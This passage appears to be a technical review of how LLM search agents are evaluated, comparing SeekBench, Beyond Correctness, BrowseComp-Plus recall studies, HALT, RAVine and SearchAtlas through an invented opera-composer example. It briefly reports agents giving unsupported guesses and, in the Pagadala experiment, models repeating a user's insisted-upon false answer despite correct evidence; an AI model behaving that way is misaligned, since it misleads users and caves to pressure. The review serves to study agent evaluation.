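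As a result, the measure gives better scores to worse behaviour on multi-hop questions. The sound two-search run has an error of 1/3 because the agent goes on to the second hop after finding good evidence for the first. A flawless four-hop run has an error of 3/5. An agent that guesses "Vienna" as soon as it reads that Marten composed the opera has an error of 0.

### When does an agent count as having recovered?

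SeekBench's third measure is *recovery*, the ability to find good evidence after poor search results. As first written, its formula gives the turn at which a run recovers as

T_recover = the first turn t at which E = 2 or the final answer is correct.

The recovery score at turn t is the share of runs that have recovered by then.

Whether the final answer is correct is judged for the whole run and applies to every turn, so any run that ends in a correct answer counts as recovered from turn 1. The invented run counts as recovered at its first turn, even though its only search so far has found a confusing page. If the agent had made the same searches but guessed "Graz", the run would have counted as recovered only once it found the encyclopedia entry.

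This makes a measure of the agent's process depend partly on its final answer. At turn 1, the recovery score can't be lower than the agent's accuracy. Shao and colleagues report that ASearcher, the agent with the highest F1, also recovered best, and that DeepResearcher, the trained agent with the lowest F1, recovered worst. They conclude that designers should prioritise adaptive searching. If they used the formula as written, part of the match between recovery and F1 is automatic. However, they also describe the measure as the chance of reaching E = 2, without mentioning the answer, so the plotted curves may follow a different definition.

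The abstract of the revised version of *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, published at ICLR 2026, describes recovery as reformulating searches after low-quality results. A correct guess doesn't fit that description. Deleting the second condition from the formula would fix this, but a run that found good evidence on its first search would still count as a recovery, even though it had nothing to recover from.

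A separate analysis in the first version uses only evidence states to track how long the evidence stayed below "good" after each kind of search. That time was shortest after refined and follow-up queries, and repeating a query barely helped. These associations may not be causal, because an agent may be able to refine a query only when earlier results have given it useful information.

### What SeekBench found

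Shao and colleagues tested six agents on three single-hop and four multi-hop question sets. One agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no search training, and another was the same model with worked examples in its prompt (*few-shot prompting*). The other four were trained with reinforcement learning.

The few-shot agent had the highest groundedness score, 0.27, above every trained agent, including Search-R1 at 0.08. The researchers conclude that training improves answers without teaching agents to ground their reasoning.

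But the scores depend heavily on what kinds of steps an agent writes. Search-R1 scored 0.63 on information synthesis, which the group singles out as its strength, and 0.08 overall. Both scores are possible only if it writes few synthesis steps. Even if none of its other steps were grounded, synthesis would make up only about 13% of its reasoning (0.08 / 0.63). That figure could be slightly higher or lower because the two averages weight runs differently.

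All six agents scored below 0.2 on planning steps. Shao and colleagues think this shows that the agents are seriously weak at breaking down questions and forming search strategies. A simpler explanation for many of the low scores is that the judge fails any plan that makes no factual claims, however sensible the plan is. "Next I need Marten's birthplace" is a good plan, but it would pass only if the agent also restated a fact it had found.

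On the timing of answers, the trained agents did better than the untrained model:

| Agent | F1 | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Few-shot | 36.0 | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
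| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |

Across the four trained agents, 35.3% of runs ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the other 64.7% of runs ended in supported answers. The invented run would not count as unsupported, because it had good evidence for the composer at step 3, even though it guessed the birthplace. Runs that end without an answer also lower the figure. Search-R1 has the lowest rate of unsupported answers and by far the highest rate of missing ones. The group calls this caution, but an agent that runs out of turns also ends without an answer.

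An appendix gives a much less favourable figure. It reports that the trained agents answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, but does not explain how this relates to the 35.3%.

The calibration errors are too close together to rank the agents, especially since flawless two-hop runs would average 0.33.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without support. Question difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since obscure questions are harder to find evidence for and harder to answer.

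The way the group cleaned the test sets also lowers the 8.4%. They removed questions that agents could answer without searching, and questions on which an agent got full marks for a speculative answer while GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason. Both filters remove correct but unsupported answers, so the 8.4% underestimates how often such answers would occur on the original sets.

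Even experts can find it difficult to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Shao and colleagues describe a ReSearch run on the question of who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The correct answer is Paddy Doherty, who won the first series shown there after Channel 5 took over the programme in 2011. The agent retrieved a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in March 2001. It wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further and answered "Jack Dee". The group presents this as a correct answer reached through ungrounded reasoning and unnecessary searches. The answer was wrong, though, and the agent had good reason to search again because the passage didn't settle the question.

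### Checking the links between steps

*Beyond Correctness* scores the links between neighbouring parts of a trajectory. Zhou and colleagues define three:

1. **Information to thought.** Does the reasoning that follows a search result make proper use of it, by summarising it, combining it with other facts or drawing a valid conclusion? Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads each pair and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Reasoning fails if it ignores or contradicts the result, or makes claims the result doesn't support.
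2. **Thought to search.** Does the query follow from a gap that the agent has just identified? The group scores this link in two ways. A model trained to recognise *entailment*, meaning that one text follows from another, treats the thought as the premise and the query as the conclusion. Claude also judges whether the query is a reasonable response to the thought, because strict entailment can miss a query that the thought only implies.
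3. **Thought to answer.** Does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer? Here the group compares the entailment model with a simple check for whether the answer's words appear in that reasoning. They prefer the word check, because the entailment model often rejected short answers that followed perfectly well.

None of the three scores uses the reference answer, so a wrong answer can pass every check. In the lucky guess, the thought "Marten was born in Vienna" supports the answer "Vienna", so the run passes on the third link. It fails on the first link because the concert programme doesn't give a birthplace. If an agent answers from memory without searching, the first link can't be scored because there is no search result.

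The word check is crude. If the agent's last thought is "Marten was born in either Vienna or Graz", either city passes as the answer. An answer of "yes" fails if the reasoning supports it without using the word "yes".

Zhou and colleagues scored six versions of three agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, all trained with rewards based on the final answer. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It uses Claude's verdicts for the first two links and the word check for the third:

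| Agent | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to search | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.935 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1, Format | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.906 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch, base | 0.396 | 0.707 | 0.869 | 0.877 |
| ReSearch, instruct | 0.415 | 0.692 | 0.808 | 0.742 |
| DeSA, 3B | 0.375 | 0.182 | 0.705 | 0.452 |
| DeSA, 7B | 0.468 | 0.255 | 0.627 | 0.575 |

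Exact match does not reliably predict the scores in the other columns. DeSA's larger version answers more questions correctly than either version of ReSearch but scores lower on every link.

Search-R1 and ReSearch had high thought-to-search scores, but DeSA's larger version scored only 0.256 on HotpotQA and its smaller version 0.361. The group nevertheless reports that all the agents scored high. Most agents made worse use of search results on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, where Search-R1's information-to-thought score fell from 0.685 to 0.564.

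Search-R1 scores 0.08 for groundedness on SeekBench and 0.685 for a similar-sounding property in Zhou and colleagues' framework. Much of the difference comes from what each framework counts. SeekBench scores every reasoning step, including the first, and counts steps with no factual claims as ungrounded. Zhou and colleagues score only the reasoning that follows a search result, and judge whether it responds properly to that result. The sound run on the opera question would score 2/3 on SeekBench and 1 on the information-to-thought link. The test sets and judges also differed, and the two groups may have tested different trained versions of Search-R1.

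### Worse reasoning, or less of it in writing?

The two versions of Search-R1 are the most puzzling pair in the table. The "Format" version received an extra reward during training for producing output in the required structure. It answers slightly more Natural Questions correctly than the ordinary version (0.488 compared with 0.480), but its information-to-thought score is much lower (0.241 compared with 0.685).

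Zhou and colleagues read some of the Format version's trajectories to find out why. After receiving documents, it often wrote nothing about them. In one example, it responded to search results by writing that it needed to find the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and then searched again. It tended to repeat this until it reached the search limit and had to answer. Its last thought was sometimes still that it needed to find out who won the prize. An answer that follows such a thought fails the word check, which explains the thought-to-answer score of 0.032.

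The judge fails these thoughts because they leave out the documents, not because they misread them or invent facts. A low information-to-thought score can therefore come from an agent that reasons badly about what it reads or from one that writes down very little.

The Format version appears to have used the documents, judging by its accuracy. Its last thought contained the answer in only about 3% of runs, but 49% of its answers were correct, so at least nine in ten of its correct answers were missing from the thought just before them. It could have produced only some of these from memory. A model of the same family and size scores 13.4% on Natural Questions when it answers directly, and 29.7% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. The remaining gap of about 19 points between 29.7% and 49% must come mostly from documents that the agent read without discussing.

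SeekBench's answer-swapping experiment points the same way. Shao and colleagues gave each trained agent the complete trajectories of other agents and asked it to write the final answers without searching again. Search-R1, despite its groundedness score of 0.08, improved the other agents' answers the most, by 1.27 F1 points on average:

| Agent writing the answers | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
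| Search-R1 | +1.27 |
| ReSearch | +0.99 |
| DeepResearcher | +0.65 |
| ASearcher | +0.33 |

Its largest gain, 3.50 points, came from the untrained model's trajectories. That would raise the untrained model's score from 33.5 to about 37.0, while Search-R1 scores 39.3 with its own searches. Better answer-writing therefore seems to explain about three-fifths of the gap between them. The researchers interpret the untrained model's gains as a sign that accuracy scores underestimate its reasoning. A more natural reading is that the model gathers better evidence than its answers suggest but uses it poorly.

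The Format version does have one visible fault, which is that it keeps searching after it has retrieved a document naming the prizewinner. It may not have recognised the name as the answer, or it may have recognised it and carried on because its training didn't penalise extra searches. Either way, the wasted searches are a defect in its behaviour, whatever its written thoughts reveal about how it reached the answer.

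The size of the gap also depends on which model does the scoring. Besides Claude, Zhou and colleagues used a smaller judge, a 14-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Claude's labels and that agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 hand-labelled examples. On Natural Questions, it gave the ordinary version 0.712 and the Format version 0.339, a gap of 0.37, compared with 0.44 when Claude was the judge. Another set of results in the same paper lists 0.762 and 0.429 for the same two agents, a gap of 0.33. The ordinary version is well ahead in all three comparisons.

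The two judges agreed on 88% of verdicts for the ordinary version but only 73% for the Format version, the lowest agreement for any agent on that test set. They may have had trouble deciding whether a thought with no reference to the documents was a failure to use them or a reasonable response to unhelpful results.

Evaluators could separate these cases by recording why each step failed. Claude's instructions already list ignored evidence, contradictions and unsupported claims, but Claude gives only a single yes or no covering all three. If nearly all of the Format version's failures were ignored evidence, its score would mostly reflect missing text. A large share of contradictions would instead point to bad reasoning. Evaluators could also stop the agent after its first useful search result and require an answer. If it answered correctly, it had already taken in the document, and its next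 thought, that it still needed to find the name, would be a poor record of what it could do.

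## Did the agent find the documents it needed, and did it use them?

An evaluator can check whether an agent found the documents it needed and used them without an LLM judge, if people have already labelled the documents that matter for each question. Every document in BrowseComp-Plus has an identifier, so a program can compare the identifiers an agent retrieved with the labelled ones. The result doesn't depend on how much of its reasoning the agent wrote down, whereas the support scores in SeekBench and *Beyond Correctness* do, which makes them hard to interpret.

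In August 2026, Liu and Zhu, with Jiaxin Mao and Tat-Seng Chua, used these labels to compare six agents built on open models. All six had the same retriever, 128-turn limit and two tools, one for searching and one for opening a document in full.

### Scoring a run from document labels

Liu and Zhu divide each run into *episodes*. An episode starts with a search and includes any documents the agent opens before its next search. Let E(q) be the evidence documents for question q, and Rₖ the evidence documents that turn up in episode k. Then

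Cₖ = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ

is all the evidence found so far. *Cumulative recall* after K episodes is the share of the evidence documents found by then, averaged over N questions:

Recall at K = (1/N) × Σ |C_K| / |E(q)|.

A run that ends before episode K keeps its final value.

Wrong and missing answers fall into two classes, which depend on the gold documents:

- **Retrieval gap:** no gold document ever appeared in the agent's results.
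- **Utilization gap:** at least one gold document appeared, but the agent still didn't answer correctly.

Suppose the opera question has three evidence documents: the encyclopedia entry on *The Salt Road*, a review of the premiere that names the composer, and Ilse Marten's biography, which is the only gold document. Suppose also that each search in this run returns five documents.

| Episode | Search | Evidence documents returned | New evidence | Recall so far |
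|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Composer of *The Salt Road* | Entry | Entry | 1/3 |
| 2 | Premiere of *The Salt Road* | Entry, review | Review | 2/3 |
| 3 | Ilse Marten opera | Entry | None | 2/3 |
| 4 | Marten conservatory records | None | None | 2/3 |

The agent then answers "Graz". This is a retrieval gap, because the biography never appeared in the search results. Liu and Zhu would call it a *last-hop* gap, since the agent found some evidence but no gold document. If it had found no evidence, the gap would be *directional*. If the fourth search had returned the biography and the agent had still answered "Graz", this would be a utilization gap.

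If the agent had guessed "Vienna" after the same four searches, its answer would count as correct. The labels could reveal that guess by showing a correct answer with no gold document to support it, but this classification covers only failures.

### Recall, context and number of searches

| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Median searches | Mean context (thousand tokens) | Runs with no answer |
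|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 83 | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 77 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 74 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 89 | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 93 | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 73 | 9.8% |

Accuracy rose almost exactly in line with recall. Its correlation with cumulative recall after 25 episodes was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but its correlation with the amount of context used was only 0.16.

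Six agents are too few for a firm conclusion about how the amount of text an agent uses relates to its accuracy. The correlation of 0.16 is based on each agent's mean. Liu and Zhu also publish medians, and those give a correlation of −0.81, which would mean that the more accurate agents tended to use less text.

The link between accuracy and recall is better supported, because it also appears in older results. Chen and colleagues published accuracy and evidence recall for ten other agents that used the same retriever, and the correlation calculated from those scores is 0.98. Individual agents can still depart from the pattern. Claude Opus 4 found 50.8% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%, but they had nearly the same accuracy, at 36.1% and 35.4%. Agents also don't need every evidence document to answer correctly. In *CORE* (2026), accuracy was higher than evidence recall for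 every system tested on a version of BrowseComp-Plus.

Liu and Zhu also conclude that more searching doesn't improve accuracy, but this depends on how much an agent already searches. Among the ten older agents, accuracy had a 0.96 correlation with the number of searches. Those agents averaged between 1 and 24 searches per question, while the medians in the newer comparison run from 14 to 33. Going from one search to ten evidently helps. Beyond that, a long run is often a sign that the agent is stuck. When the six agents disagreed on a question, those that got it right had made 14 fewer searches on average.

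All six agents used the same retriever, but their gold recall still differed by as much as 26 points, so Liu and Zhu attribute retrieval gaps to poor queries. Poor queries explain the differences between agents, but a better retriever can also help agents find the missing documents. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with the neural retriever, GPT-5's evidence recall rose from 61.7% to 79.0%.

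### Equal accuracy, different failures

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the six agents. Most of these gaps were directional, meaning the agent never found any evidence document. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which had 52.0% of its errors in the utilization class. Its accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so the two would look equal on a leaderboard even though they fail in different ways.

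Retrieval gaps, errors where the agent found no gold document, make up 52% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors and 48% of Kimi K2.6's. The difference is much larger when unfinished runs are excluded. Kimi K2.6's unfinished runs count as errors, and most of them had found no gold document. Among the questions it answered, only 24.4% of its errors were retrieval gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every run, so its share stays above half. When Kimi K2.6 gives a wrong answer, a gold document has usually appeared in its results, so better queries would help it less than they would help DeepSeek V4 Pro.

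Whether agents fail mainly at finding documents or at using them depends on the questions. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to agents that never established a reliable direction for their search. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which uses questions set in Korean contexts, reports many failures in which the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the main problem on HotpotQA and MuSiQue was combining the evidence rather than finding it.

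A utilization gap can have causes other than the agent misreading the evidence. The search tool showed at most 512 tokens of each document, and the agents opened a median of only one to three documents per question. A gold document can therefore appear in the results without the agent seeing the sentence it needs. The agent may also lack an earlier hop. If it finds Marten's biography but nothing that connects Marten with the opera, it has no reason to think the birthplace is relevant.

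Some answers may also have been marked wrong only because of their format. Liu and Zhu compared the spelling of each wrong answer with the reference answer and attributed 17.7% to 19.9% of the errors by Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5 to formatting differences, such as added explanation. They estimate that cleaning up the output would correct roughly that share of the errors.

This is probably too generous. An answer needs a similarity of only 0.6 to qualify. "Vienne", a town in France, scores 0.83 against "Vienna", and "1987" scores 0.75 against "1988". GPT-4o had also judged the qualifying answers wrong, and an LLM judge can usually recognize a correct answer despite differences in formatting.

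To estimate how much perfect retrieval would help, Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the labelled documents and no search tools. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 reached 93.5%, and annotators confirmed that the remaining questions were answerable from the documents.

Better retrieval alone would probably help less than these figures suggest. GPT-4o did just as well (87.4%) with only the gold documents, so it rarely needed the documents for the earlier hops. But a search agent may need those hops to pick out the gold document from everything else it has retrieved.

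### Searches that added no evidence

In 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes, the agents found no new evidence documents. They found only evidence they already had in 20% to 29% of episodes, and no evidence at all in 50% to 70%.

A question has about six evidence documents on average, and the agents averaged 20 to 32 searches. Even if an agent found every evidence document, one at a time, roughly 70% to 80% of its searches would find no new ones. The share of searches that find nothing new therefore reflects the length of the runs more than the quality of a typical search.

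A search can also be useful without finding evidence. One question describes a US state through clues such as its population growth and asks for a bird. Kimi K2.6 tried one state after another, checked each against the clues, and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches. Its searches about the wrong states would count as unproductive, but they helped rule those states out. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches.

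Agents found about half of their evidence in the first five of 25 episodes. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the agent found its last new evidence document. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. They based this on when gold documents first appeared and did not stop any runs early to test it.

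Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, tested early stopping. Their method starts with a list of the claims needed for each hop of a question. After each search, a small model checks whether the retrieved sentences support every claim, and the agent stops once they do. When the claims came from the test sets' annotations, a 3-billion-parameter agent ran 20% to 45% fewer search rounds on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and its exact-match score changed by no more than 1.5 points. The reduction in search rounds was smaller when a model wrote the claims from the question alone.

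These conditions were favourable because the agent searched only the paragraphs supplied with each question, which always included the evidence. When it searched all of Wikipedia, the method rarely found enough support to stop the agent.

The same check showed the opposite fault in a 7-billion-parameter agent, which stopped searching on 51% of HotpotQA questions before it had evidence for every hop. When Roh and Han made it continue on those questions, its exact-match score rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. A general limit on searches would save the first agent effort but wouldn't help the second.

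### Why do agents rarely succeed without a gold document if they know so many answers?

On 366 of the 830 questions, at least one of the six agents retrieved a gold document and at least one did not. On those questions, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and those that did not were right 2.2% of the time. Liu and Zhu take the 2.2% as an upper limit on how often agents answer from memory.

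This seems to conflict with the closed-book results in *LiveBrowseComp*, where three of the same models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6) answered 22.5% to 25.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without search tools.

Those are pass@4 scores, while each of the six agents had one attempt. By the formula given earlier, the models' average accuracy per attempt could be as low as 6% or 7%. Even that is about three times 2.2%, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference.

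The choice of questions explains some of the rest. The 366 questions exclude those on which all six agents found a gold document, which are probably about better-known subjects. Each of the three models answered roughly 190 to 210 questions closed-book, and many of those may be among the 464 questions outside the comparison. The failed searches also came disproportionately from weaker agents. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which the closed-book figures don't cover, found no gold document on about 40% of all questions.

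Memory can also help an agent find the gold document. For example, an agent that already suspects Vienna might search for "Ilse Marten born Vienna". If it finds the document and answers correctly, the answer counts as a success with a gold document.

Suppose an agent knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and uses those answers to find a gold document for each one. It also finds a gold document for 50 of the other 80 questions. For the remaining 30, it has no gold document and doesn't know the answer, so it could well get them all wrong. Its accuracy without a gold document would then be 0%, even though it could answer 20% of the questions closed-book.

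There is good evidence that search agents use what they already know when they write queries. More than half of the queries in *LiveBrowseComp* began with the model's own ideas, and *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes expand their queries from prior knowledge.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested the effect directly by giving two agents the correct answer as a hint before they searched. Qwen3.5's gold recall rose from 50.4% to 57.9%, and Nemotron's from 24.6% to 35.2%. Accuracy rose more, by 17 and 21 points, so the agents probably also repeated the hint in some runs without finding support for it.

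An agent may not give an answer it remembers when its searches fail. In the blocked searches of *LiveBrowseComp*, the same three models had pass@4 scores of 2.3% to 9.4%. These scores are consistent with an accuracy of around 2% per attempt, so the two sets of results agree when the conditions are similar.

The 2.2% measures how often agents are right after failing to find a gold document, and is not an upper limit on how much memory contributes to their successes. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at writing queries from the knowledge that informs those queries. An evaluator could separate the two by recording each model's closed-book answers and comparing how often it finds gold documents for questions it knows and questions it doesn't.

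The 2.2% is more useful as a check on the labels. Documents without a gold label may still contain the answer, which would make some retrieval gaps false. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) found this was common in a set of multi-turn conversations. When the results included no gold document, they still contained the answer 28% of the time with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest.

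If unlabelled documents often contained the answer on BrowseComp-Plus, agents without a gold document would succeed much more often. Assuming agents use these documents as effectively as gold ones, they could have supplied the answer in only about 3% of those runs (2.2 / 73.8). But *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) found that some documents labelled gold don't contain the answer, which could make a retrieval gap look like a utilization gap.

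### Putting the evidence in front of the agent

A correlation between recall and accuracy doesn't show that giving an agent the right document would correct its answer. In November 2026, Pagadala and colleagues tested whether it would by collecting each model's wrong closed-book answers, replaying them in the conversation and controlling what evidence the model received.

The larger experiment used no search tools. Four open models received passages that included the correct answer, with or without their earlier mistake. In one version, the conversation showed the model stating its wrong answer with confidence. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no wrong answer:

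| Model | Model had stated the wrong answer | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models almost always corrected themselves when the only obstacle was their own earlier mistake. Nemotron often repeated its mistake even though the correct answer was available to it. When the user insisted on a false answer, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer more often than it agreed. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since the user was asking it to confirm something false, but the scoring counts them as lost answers.

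A smaller experiment gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search tools and about 25 questions each. Without help, the gold page appeared in the results in 31% to 44% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether the conversation included the wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues then intervened in two ways:

- **Placing the gold page first in the first search results.** The agents saw its title and a 500-character preview but opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, and the gain for Nemotron could be due to chance.
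- **Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation.** Accuracy rose by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, compared with unaided search. Compared with receiving an irrelevant passage, the gains were 51 and 22 points.

Under Liu and Zhu's classification, every failure with the gold page placed first would be a utilization gap. But the agents often failed to open the page, which needs a different fix from misreading it. Recording which documents an agent opened and which passages it received would distinguish these two failures.

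Nemotron also often failed to stop and answer, which was its main fault in the 51 runs where the decisive passage was already in the conversation. In 19 of those runs, it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and then returned an empty answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. With the same passages and no search tools, it was right 89% of the time.

A related comparison on 100 questions weakens the case that higher recall causes higher accuracy. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results per search from five to 20 in conversations that contained a wrong hint. Gold recall rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0. If each extra gold document helped as much as the gap between 73.8% and 2.2% implies, accuracy should have risen by about 6 points. Results further down the list may help less because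 agents seldom open them. Stronger agents may also be better at both finding and using evidence, which would make the effect of recall look larger than it is when comparing agents.

In a separate test with invented documents, the scoring program marked many correct answers wrong. All 800 of a small model's answers were correct, but the program accepted only 154 of the 400 given without a wrong hint and none of the 400 given with one. The model had added a source marker to many of its answers, as its instructions required, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer.

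### Search quality and the quality of a report

Labelled documents can also score agents that write long reports. Xu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *RAVine*, took 84 questions that people had typed into Bing and a fixed collection of about 11 million web pages, some of which carry relevance labels. They scored each report for *completeness*, the weighted share of important facts it covers, and scored the searches separately:

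- *Search recall* is the share of the relevant pages that the agent found.
- *Search precision* is the share of all returned results that are relevant, counting repeats.
- *Search gain* is the average share of the relevant pages that each search adds.

The invented opera run has a recall of 2/3. Four of its 20 results are evidence documents, so its precision is 0.2. Those four include the opera entry three times, so repeated results can raise precision. The run's gain is 2/3 divided by four searches, or 1/6. Gain falls with every search that finds no new evidence documents, even if the search was reasonable.

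The models that searched best did not write the most complete reports. Among nine configurations of open models with a 32,000-token limit, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest search recall, 8.8%, but its completeness score was only 24.0%. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had the lowest recall, 5.0%, and the highest completeness, 43.5%. Across all runs, Xu and colleagues found no significant positive correlation between completeness and search precision.

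They attribute this partly to memory. For some models, more than half of the completeness score came from runs that had found no relevant page. In the runs that had found one, precision and completeness were more closely related. They may credit too much to memory, because an agent searching 11 million pages could easily have used a relevant page that nobody had labelled.

Unfinished runs appear to score zero for completeness, so a model that often fails to deliver a report gets a low average even if its finished reports are good. Dividing each score by the share of runs completed puts all six Qwen3 configurations between 40% and 44%, so most of the difference among them comes from how often they finished.

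The contrast with BrowseComp-Plus probably comes more from the questions than from the measures. A model can cover much of an everyday topic from memory, so poor searching has little effect on its answer. When the question is about an obscure fact, an agent that misses every gold document almost always answers incorrectly.

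## Can each part of an answer be traced back to a search?

An evaluator can often trace each part of an answer to a search by matching a name or date in it with the search result that supplied it. Document labels show which useful pages an agent retrieved, but not which page led to which later query or which page supports a given part of the answer. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li et al., 2026) turns each trajectory into a graph that records these links. The method needs no reference answer or labelled documents, so it also works on the open web.

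### Turning a run into a graph

Each query is a node, together with its results and any pages the agent opened from them. The question and the final answer are nodes too. A separate *prior-knowledge* node stands for anything that came from neither the question nor an earlier search. Four kinds of arrow, or edge, connect the nodes:

- *Constraint-use* edges run from the question to a query that targets one of its requirements.
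- *Evidence-use* edges run from a query to a later query, or to the answer, that uses something the first query found.
- *Failure-response* edges run from a failed search to the query that tries to make up for it.
- *Prior-knowledge* edges run from the prior-knowledge node to a query or answer with unsourced content.

The graph is built in three stages:

1. A program lists the queries and their results, detects failed searches, and links the question to queries that mention its requirements.
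2. A language model takes one query at a time and looks for the earlier results that supplied its content. It keeps the smallest set of sources that explains the query, preferring recent ones.
3. The model splits the final answer into factual units, such as names, dates and numbers, and links each unit to the searches that support it. A unit with no support gets an edge from the prior-knowledge node.

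Here is an invented run on the longer opera question, which asks for the river that flows through the birthplace of the composer of *The Salt Road*:

| Node | Query or answer | Result | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salt Road composer | Only a novel | Question |
| 2 | Salt Road opera composer | Ilse Marten | Question; failed search 1 |
| 3 | Ilse Marten birthplace | Vienna | Question; evidence from 2 |
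| 4 | Ilse Marten Graz | Nothing useful | Evidence from 2; prior knowledge ("Graz") |
| 5 | River through Vienna | Danube | Question; evidence from 3 |
| Answer | The Danube | | Evidence from 5 |

The answer traces back through searches 5, 3 and 2. The graph would look the same if the agent had already known the answer, and other checks of support have the same limitation.

### Measuring the shape of the support

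Sang and colleagues score *sequential* and *parallel* questions differently. In a sequential question, the agent has to identify one thing before it can look up the next, as in the river question. In a parallel question, every condition applies to the same target, so the agent can check them in any order.

The measures of path shape use only evidence-use edges that lie on a path to the answer. If there are n of these edges, then

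backbone concentration (sequential) = edges on the longest path to the answer / n

answer-path directness (parallel) = edges that end at the answer / n.

The other two measures also have a version for each type:

| | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint grounding | Share of the question's requirements used along the longest path | Share used in queries that directly support the answer |
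| Prior-knowledge reliance | 1 if the answer itself draws on unsourced content, otherwise 0 | Use of unsourced content in queries that directly support the answer, divided by the number of those queries |

In the invented run, the three evidence edges that lead to the answer (2 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to the answer) are all on one path, so backbone concentration is 1. That path uses every requirement, so constraint grounding is also 1. Prior-knowledge reliance is 0 because "Graz" appears only in a search that contributed nothing to the answer.

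A longer answer could lower the first score, concentration, even if the agent searched in the same way. If the agent wrote "the Danube, which flows through Vienna, where Ilse Marten was born", searches 2 and 3 might each gain a direct edge to the answer, and concentration would then be 3/5.

For a parallel example, suppose the question asks which composer wrote *The Salt Road*, was born in Vienna and taught in Graz. The agent finds Marten by searching for the opera, confirms the birthplace with a second search, and answers. If both searches support the answer directly and the first also informs the second, directness is 2/3. Constraint grounding is also 2/3, because the agent never checked whether Marten taught in Graz.

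### How accurate are the graphs?

To validate the method, two people independently labelled 100 trajectories, and five of the researchers settled the disagreements. The resulting graphs contained 7,432 edges. F1, calculated here on edges instead of words, averaged 0.860 with GPT-5.2 as the attribution model. Three other models scored between 0.814 and 0.846.

The edges that matter most are less reliable than that average suggests. Evidence-use edges scored 0.769 and prior-knowledge edges 0.758, compared with 0.957 for constraint-use edges, many of which a program can find by matching words. About a fifth of the evidence edges the model drew were wrong, and it missed about a fifth of the true ones.

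Breaking the job into small decisions makes the graph much more accurate. When GPT-5.2 had to draw the whole graph in one step, its F1 on the 50 BrowseComp trajectories was 0.072, mostly because it left out nearly all the edges. The staged method costs about $1.88 per trajectory with the same model.

### Do better-supported answers tend to be correct?

Sang and colleagues applied the method to 1,350 trajectories, from five agents answering 270 questions each. They put the three measures on a common scale and combined them into one score by adding path shape and constraint grounding and subtracting prior-knowledge reliance. They then calculated the score's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one by the same agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

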